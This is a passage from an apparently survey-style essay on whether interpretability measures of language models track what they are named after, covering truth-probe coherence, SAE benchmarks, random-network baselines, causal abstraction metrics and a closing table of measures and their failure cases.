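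The two tests changed different things, so together they do not show that the models' beliefs stayed firm while their answers wavered. Retraining the probe moved the boundary between "true" and "not true" but left every activation as it was. The small losses show that real truths lie far enough from invented statements for the boundary to move without excluding many of those truths. The prompt changed the model's input, and nobody applied the original probe to the resulting activations.

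### A test of outputs against the axioms

The most detailed recent check of the axioms concerns the probabilities that models output, not their activations. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 items that each had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. They asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of opposite questions. They tested Jev, a commercial model that answers with a probability instead of text, and the language model Qwen3.8-27B, whose probabilities they obtained in two ways:

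| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of a pair's sum from 1 | Both answers below 0.5 | Both answers above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 pair | 31 pairs |
| Qwen, probability of "yes" as the next token | 0.293 | 196 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Qwen, probability stated in its reply | 0.122 | 10 pairs | 47 pairs |

Jev was the most coherent, but its errors were about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. Its probabilities for the three labels also summed to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

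The two rows for Qwen come from the same model and questions, but their errors mostly go in opposite directions. Qwen tends to reject both a statement and its negation when judged by its next-token probabilities, and more often accepts both when judged by its stated probabilities. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the readout and not from the model's underlying judgement. Two wordings of the same question can also give different probabilities. For Jev, asking whether a label is "not X" and asking whether it is "Y or Z" gave probabilities that differed by 0.06, about as much as its error on negation.

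### Should a language model be coherent at all?

One objection to all these tests is that the norms of rationality don't apply to language models. A toaster has no contradictory beliefs, but that doesn't make it rational. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) accepts the objection for models trained only to predict text. A false belief is defective, but an internal state of such a model works as it should if it helps to predict the next word, whether or not it is true. People also often contradict one another in the training text, so a model that captures the text well might be incoherent for good reason.

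Their reply is that later training can give the internal states a new purpose. If people reward a model for truthful answers, truth becomes part of what those states are for, and then the usual argument for the axioms applies. Take credences of 0.8 in a statement and 0.5 in its negation. We can measure their inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances from the right values, which are 1 for whichever is true and 0 for the other. Lowering both credences by 0.15 makes them sum to 1:

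| Credences | Inaccuracy if the statement is true | Inaccuracy if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.290 | 0.890 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whatever the facts are. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that every set of credences that violates the probability axioms has such a coherent alternative, so anyone who aims at accuracy has a reason to be coherent.

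The weak point is the assumption that such training aims at truth. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. They also point out that training a model on contradictory text and then rewarding it for truthfulness creates conflicting demands, so an inconsistency might mean that the model failed to be truthful or that it succeeded in reproducing the text. To tell these apart, researchers would need to control how contradictory the original training text was.

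Herrmann and Levinstein can measure coherence without settling this debate, because they use it to judge whether calling a representation a belief helps us explain and predict what the model does. If the readings are wildly incoherent, calling it a belief doesn't help much, whether or not the incoherence is a fault in the model.

Hofweber and colleagues also define a model's credence in a statement as the probability that it answers yes divided by the probability that it answers either yes or no. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6, "no" has 0.2 and evasive replies make up the rest, the credence is 0.75. Li and colleagues used nearly the same next-token method on Qwen, so Qwen's credences in this sense are far from coherent. But the definition covers only what shows in a model's answers, and Hofweber and colleagues say that it fails for a model that can lie, which is the case people want probes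 for.

### An incoherent model or a bad probe?

If a probe gives 0.8 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation, the model may lack a consistent belief about the statement, or the probe may be measuring something other than belief. Bao and colleagues attribute the failures on negation to the model rather than the probes. The same four kinds of probe failed on Llama-2-7B and succeeded on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so they can evidently find a consistent truth direction when a model has one. Bao and colleagues also found that true and false statements were clearly separated in Llama-2-7B on only one of the six topics.

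This is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the probes. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will use whatever best separates the true ones from the false ones. In a weaker model, that could be whether the words go together, even if the model also has a fainter truth direction. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on one kind of truth did miss a general direction that joint training found. A fairer test of Llama-2-7B would train probes on affirmative and negated statements together and test them on new topics.

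Comparing several probes on one model is another way to tell whether an inconsistency comes from the probe or the model. Kaiser and Enderby asked Qwen3-32B whether it is conscious, and whether it is *not* conscious, in about fifty different ways. The model mostly gave consistent denials that it is conscious, and the logistic regression probe's readings mostly agreed with them. But for several questions, the other two probes gave a low probability to both the claim and its negation. With only one of those two probes, we might have concluded that the model had incoherent beliefs about itself.

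They chose between the probes using questions with known answers. When they told the model to always say yes, the mass-mean probe's average reading for claims that the model is conscious rose from about 0.15 to 0.79, in line with the model's output. The logistic regression probe's average stayed below 0.25, and it was also more accurate on the test questions with known answers. Its accuracy is a better reason to prefer it than the consistency of its readings, because its training data contained both versions of each question with opposite labels, which taught it to give them opposite answers.

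A readout method can make any model appear coherent. If the readings for a statement and its negation are 0.8 and 0.5, dividing each by their sum gives 0.62 and 0.38, which obey the probability axioms but contain no new information about what the model believes. Coherent readings are therefore weak evidence of coherent beliefs if the method guarantees coherence, as this rescaling does, or trains for it, as the method of Burns and colleagues does.

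A more informative test is whether a probe's reading predicts something that played no part in training the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues ran this test on their personas. The model defended about 7 per cent of claims whose probe reading was one standard deviation below average, and about 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, so the probe misses most of what determines whether the model defends a claim. A similar test for incoherent pairs would check whether a model with high readings for both a statement and its negation relies on the statement in some tasks and its negation in others.

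## Do these numbers measure what they are named after?

Rescaling a truth probe's readings can make them look coherent without changing the model's beliefs. Other measures can also look right for reasons unrelated to the property they are named after. Psychologists face this problem with traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a measure tracks the property it is meant to measure.

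Psychologists check whether a questionnaire measures what it is named after by comparing its results with other evidence. A new anxiety questionnaire should agree with other measures of anxiety, such as clinicians' ratings. Its scores should not simply reflect something else, such as tiredness. It should also give the right answer when the truth is already known, for example by separating people with an anxiety disorder from people without one. All three checks also work for neural networks, although the third usually needs a specially built test case.

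### Can a measurement procedure be wrong?

In 1927, the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a scientific concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. On this view, called operationalism, length measured with a ruler and length measured with light signals are strictly two concepts. The complexity of a feature would likewise be whatever the formula for K yields, so K could not mismeasure it.

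Operationalism is a useful warning against trusting names. People call both topological similarity and C(Z) compositionality, but the two moved in opposite directions in several tests, so we shouldn't assume they measure the same thing. However, a strict operationalist can never correct a measure, because the measure defines the concept. K is high for any feature that varies little, even one that a probe can read perfectly from every layer. Most researchers would rather fix the formula than call such a feature complex, which makes sense only if they have some idea of complexity apart from the formula.

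That idea doesn't have to be exact. Early thermometer makers couldn't compare their instruments with the true temperature, but they could compare them with each other and with fixed points such as boiling water. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) describes construct validity in similar terms. Acceptable procedures should agree, and systematic disagreement between them is a sign that the measurement has failed, not just noise.

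### Do measures of the same property agree?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection. One trains a probe that can use only a few latents. Another, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one class, such as a profession, and checks whether probes for other classes still work.

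On four SAEs with very different settings, the tests broadly agreed about which were better, with a correlation of 0.44 between their rankings. Researchers usually compare similar SAEs, but on four that differed in only one setting, the correlation was 0.08. Two versions of the same probing test, one using a single latent and the other using ten, tended to rank these similar SAEs in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4.

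Some of the variation in these scores is noise. Chanin ran each test five times on one unchanged SAE. The average TPP score with 50 latents removed was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 before we could reliably tell them apart from one run of each. For the best probing test, the average was 0.800 and a difference of 0.008 would be enough.

A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, because even an arbitrary function of the latents would give the same result every time. With 500 latents removed, TPP scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

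Agreement between methods is also limited as evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that it is easier to establish whether methods agree than whether any of them is correct.

### High scores for noise

The easiest way to know what score a metric should give is to build the representation by hand. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) does this to test metrics that measure whether a representation has recovered the true factors behind its data. The most common one, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each true factor with one number in the representation and averages the correlations within the pairs. The mean similarity that researchers use to compare two SAE dictionaries works in much the same way.

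A representation made of random numbers should score about 0. But MCC picks the best match for each factor, and with many random numbers to choose from, some will match well by luck. If the representation has m numbers and the test uses n examples, the score for pure noise is roughly

√(2 ln m / n)

With 100 examples, the score is 0.21 for 10 random numbers per example and 0.37 for 1,000, so adding dimensions raises the score of an encoder that has learned nothing. In one of Joshi and colleagues' tests, with half as many dimensions as examples, noise scored 0.83.

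They conclude that the ratio m/n governs this error and warn against using MCC when it exceeds about 0.1. Their formula doesn't quite support this. At a ratio of one half, it gives 0.57 with 5 dimensions and 10 examples but only 0.11 with 500 dimensions and 1,000 examples. At that ratio it never exceeds about 0.61, so it doesn't explain the 0.83 either, although it holds only up to a constant factor. They also recommend reporting a random encoder's score next to the real one, which works regardless of the formula.

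MCC also depends partly on how correlated the true factors are with each other. Suppose the true factors are an animal's size and weight, on scales with equal variance, and a representation stores two mixtures of them, 3 × size + 2 × weight and 2 × size + 3 × weight. If size and weight are uncorrelated, MCC is 0.83. If their correlation is 0.9, MCC is 0.98, even though the mixtures are the same. The R² of a linear probe avoids both errors, but it can't distinguish mixed factors from separate ones because the probe can undo the mixing. None of the metrics met all four of the paper's requirements.

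### Interpretable latents in random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it is another case where we know part of the answer. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on copies with random weights. It uses a common automated test in which a language model describes each latent and then uses the description to predict where the latent is active.

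In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Replacing each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word appeared lowered the scores nearly to chance, so the test did detect the complete absence of structure.

One explanation is that text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and that a random network preserves much of this sparsity. A latent that responds only to the word "serendipitous" is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything. The automated score could then be a good measure of how well a description fits a latent without being evidence that the network learned the feature.

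Heap and colleagues found that a different statistic, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, did separate trained networks from random ones. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if features become more abstract, while latents in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Earlier experiments on one-layer transformers and on chess-playing models had also found clear differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap in small models than in big ones, and they suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts aren't necessarily rare.

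Testing for seed stability partly addresses this problem, because it rules out most of the well-described latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in a random GPT-2. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) relied on properties of the whole dictionary rather than individual latents. It repeated its experiments with three SAE initialisations and found nearly identical results for these properties, even though the individual latents differed. The properties are therefore reproducible, but those of a random network might be too.

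In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the network. They froze either its encoder or its decoder directions at random values, or let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from their starting values. These SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on automated descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same on changing specific facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

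The version with limited movement is less random than it sounds, because each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees while keeping the required cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 to it. Such a dictionary should still have low seed stability. If two runs start in unrelated directions and both turn 37 degrees towards the same feature, the resulting latents have a similarity of only about 0.36.

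Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more frequent than others. Four SAE designs each explained 71 per cent of the variance, but the best of them, TopK, recovered only 43 per cent of the features. The other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most frequent ones. The task was possible in principle, since TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features when all were equally frequent.

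### Explanations of systems we already understand

Some measures apply to explanations rather than features, and these also need test cases with known answers. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, July 2026) collects ten simulated systems with accepted explanations. One is a gas of particles, which the gas laws explain. Another is a transformer that researchers compiled from a known sorting program. The paper also includes invalid explanations for each system and tests whether more than thirty metrics can distinguish these from the accepted ones.

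The most successful metrics came from causal abstraction, the idea that an explanation is valid if changing a part of it has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the system. A map specifies which parts of the explanation correspond to which parts of the system. The paper's own metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), is the average distance between what the explanation predicts and what the system does over many random changes.

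CAE also changes parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation of a lamp mentions only switch A. The circuit also has a switch B that reverses the effect of A when it is on, but B is always off. The explanation fits every observation and passes every test on A, and only flipping B exposes the mistake. In six tests with deliberately subtle errors, CAE detected all six. Versions of CAE that left the omitted parts unchanged detected four. Interchange intervention accuracy, a popular patching-based metric for neural networks that checks only the output, detected two.

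Probing accuracy, description length and similarity between representations were among the metrics that failed to detect these errors consistently. This isn't very surprising, because Méloux and colleagues designed the errors to be invisible without interventions or to appear only under particular ones. The failures show that an accurate probe or a short description is weak evidence for a causal explanation, but they don't show that the metrics are bad at measuring what they are meant to measure.

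Rare mistakes take many tests to find. If an explanation is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, it takes about 300 random tests to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the mistake. In the sorting transformers, the number of tests needed grew in line with the rarity of the mistake and did not depend on network size.

### Close values in the wrong order

Even when we know the right values, we have to decide what counts as being close to them. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, argue that for concepts such as "round", only the order of the scores carries meaning. Here are one person's roundness scores and those of two imaginary models:

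| Object | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 1 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Plum | 2 | 2.6 | 20 |
| Orange | 3 | 2.4 | 30 |
| Marble | 4 | 4.1 | 40 |

Model A has an average error of 0.35, compared with 22.5 for model B. But model A ranks the plum as rounder than the orange, while model B's ranking is correct.

Barbiero and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with artificial data. An ordinary network trained to match the scores had the lowest average error but reversed the most pairs, while a network with the ordering built into its structure had a higher error and reversed the fewest. The researchers assigned the scores to the data points at random, which makes reversals more likely than for a concept that varies smoothly.

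For some properties, a measure has to do more than put items in the right order. A truth probe can rank statements perfectly and still give scores that violate the probability axioms, so researchers have to decide which aspects of a property matter before they choose an error measure.

### Different dictionaries, probes and maps

A network's score can change with the method used to measure it. Barbiero and colleagues tested two models that process images and text. They showed each model pairs of pictures of a handwritten digit and asked which picture was redder. The answer could change when they swapped the pictures. For one of the models, Moondream2, they then ranked the pictures by comparing its internal representation of each one with its representations of reference pictures ordered by redness. This ranking was perfect. The model had enough information to rank the pictures consistently,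 but its concept of red would have scored as incoherent on a measure based on its answers.

More powerful methods don't solve the problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between a network and an algorithm can be any function, then under reasonable assumptions every network maps onto every algorithm. The map itself can perform the computation credited to the network, much as a lookup table can make any language compositional. Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but then the result depends on the assumption that the network represents things linearly. CAE has the same weakness because it tests whichever map researchers give it, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could pass.

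### Simple in which language?

Measures of description length depend on a reference language, and no neutral one exists. An electrical example from Joshi and colleagues shows that this isn't only a problem for odd words like "grue". The voltage across a resistor equals the current times the resistance:

V = I × R

A network can represent current and resistance as basic features and derive voltage as their product, or it can start with voltage and resistance and derive current by dividing one by the other. Nothing in the physics makes either choice simpler. If resistance depends on temperature, then temperature and current are enough to determine all four quantities.

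The number of features has the same ambiguity. A network can reasonably have separate features for temperature, resistance, current and voltage, or only for temperature and current. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and that the representation alone doesn't determine it. A measure with a fixed list of four "true" features would give the two-feature network a lower score.

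### From single features to a whole network

Individual features can score well even when the network as a whole represents the data poorly. In one of Joshi and colleagues' tests, an encoder kept one of ten independent factors and discarded the rest. MCC was still a perfect 1, because it counts only the factors that have a match.

The average complexity of a network's features also doesn't measure how much computation the whole network does. Suppose two networks each have ten features, each with a complexity K of 0.7. In the first, the features share nearly all of their processing and differ only in the last step. In the second, each feature has its own processing. The average K is the same, but the second network does far more computation. To describe the whole network, we also need to know how its features depend on one another.

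*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. Barez and colleagues propose assessing completeness separately from stability, causal validity and whether people can understand the result. They suggest measuring completeness by the share of variance or model performance that an explanation does not account for. This helps, but the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues show that an SAE can account for most of the variance and still miss most of the features.

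### When a measure becomes a training target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. This can happen when researchers train a network to improve its score. The incoherence penalty for BERT's word features had this problem, because the network could reduce the penalty by moving two large groups of words further apart.

Barbiero and colleagues wanted a network's predictions to depend only on a given concept, so that changing the input without changing the concept would leave the prediction unchanged. They penalised violations of this condition at a single input. After about 1,000 passes through the training data, the network met the condition at that input almost as well as a network with the condition built into its architecture. At most other inputs, its predictions still depended on things other than the concept, so checking only the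 penalised input would have wrongly suggested that the penalty had worked.

A penalty can also target something slightly weaker than the property people want. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model with "known" and "unknown" concepts and a training penalty that makes the two sets linearly independent. Linear independence lets researchers add up the two sets' contributions to the output, but it doesn't guarantee that the sets contain different information. If x is equally likely to be positive or negative, x and x² can have a correlation of zero even though x determines x².

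One safeguard is to keep some measures out of training. For this model, one such measure is whether each concept's direction points towards words with related meanings, which no part of the training directly rewards. A good result on this check is better evidence than a low penalty. But the safeguard weakens if developers repeatedly use the same check to choose between models. SAEBench has this problem on a larger scale, because researchers build on whichever SAE design scores best. When Chanin trained four similar designs with three seeds each, several of the tests ranked a different design first for each seed.

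### What if networks don't consist of features?

Most of these measures assume that a network has features to measure. The weak version is that networks represent *some* properties as directions, and there is a lot of evidence for it. The strong feature hypothesis is that a network's entire computation consists of operations on such directions, each with a meaning people can understand. If the strong version is true, a large enough dictionary would completely describe the network.

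One objection is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere in particular. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program might choose one move over another because it has searched thousands of continuations. We could find internal states for the position and the chosen move, but perhaps none for the reason the move is better, since that reason lies in the search as a whole. If a language model had a goal in this tacit way, someone could inspect every feature and not find the goal.

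Finding a feature for Arabic text doesn't explain how the network recognises Arabic, because something has to compute that feature. If every explanation were another meaningful feature, the explanations would never end, so at some point there has to be processing that doesn't consist of further concepts. Even an explicit internal variable may mean nothing in terms of the input. For example, a network that repeats a procedure might count the repetitions, and no collection of example texts would reveal what that variable is for.

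*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although some features need several dimensions. Small recurrent networks do have clearly non-linear representations. This is decent evidence that large language models represent explicit variables linearly, but most of the tools researchers search with are linear and may miss other representations. The evidence also doesn't cover tacit knowledge, which wouldn't appear as a variable at all.

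Another reply is to broaden the definition of a feature to include curved or more complicated structures. This may well be right for things like the time of year, but every broadening makes the hypothesis harder to refute. At the extreme, Sutter and colleagues proved that if any structure can count as a feature, we can find any algorithm in any network.

Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which is the real level, and they judge each description by how well it helps them predict and intervene. Features could be useful parts in the same sense. This seems the strongest reply, but accepting it means giving up on a complete list of features. A feature's complexity or coherence would also depend on how the network was divided, so researchers would have to report how they divided it. The objection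 matters less for measures that don't need a list of features, such as the local learning coefficient.

### The main measures and what fools them

| Property | Quantity | Key assumption | A case that fools it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational complexity of a feature | K, which is 1 minus the average V-information across layers | Every layer makes the feature as linearly readable as it can | A feature that becomes readable early and then fades gets a high K |
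| Length of an explanation | Bits per activation in an SAE's code | Shorter codes are easier to understand | A zip file is short but unreadable |
| Number of features in a layer | F, the exponential of the entropy of the latents' shares of activity | The SAE has found the real features | Four independent features with unequal activity can count as 2.56 |
| Complexity of a network | Local learning coefficient, λ | Functions that occupy more of the parameter space are simpler | An architecture that represents "grue" more easily than "green" |
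| Compositionality | C(Z), a ratio of description lengths | The shortest program describes activations with sentences | With a million inputs, a lookup table scores almost as high as a simple rule |
| Reconstruction from parts | Tree reconstruction error | We know the parts and the kind of rule that combines them | A speaker that sends the same message for every object has no error |
| Additivity of effects | SAR₁, the variance that the best additive model leaves unexplained | The SAE contains what the model uses | An SAE that misses half of it can still score close to 0 |
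| Seed stability | Share of latents with a match in another run | Each feature is a single direction | Two dictionaries describe the same plane with different axes and fail to match |
| Geometric stability | Shesha, the agreement between distances in two halves of the dimensions | The layer's own axes matter | Random numbers spread over 64 dimensions score 0.90 |
| Coherence of a concept | Share of variance along the first principal component | We have chosen and weighted the right properties | Two unrelated clusters score 0.93 |
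| Coherence of a layer's features | ε, a limit on how scattered each feature's inputs are | Inputs that are close in the network really belong together | A network places unrelated inputs next to each other |
| Orderly internal organisation | Share of small weight changes that leave a picture recognisable | The network has no duplicate mechanisms | A network averages a hundred copies of one mechanism |
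| Belief coherence | Distance from 1 of the summed readings for a statement and its negation | The probe reads what the model believes | A probe tracks what most people believe |
| Interpretability of a latent | How well a written description predicts its activity | Latents that are easy to describe are features the network learned | An SAE trained on a random network scores well |
| Recovery of true factors | MCC, the average correlation of matched pairs | The factors are unrelated and the examples plentiful | An encoder that keeps one factor in ten scores 1 |
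| Validity of an explanation | Causal abstraction error | The map between explanation and network is not contrived | A complicated map does the work itself |
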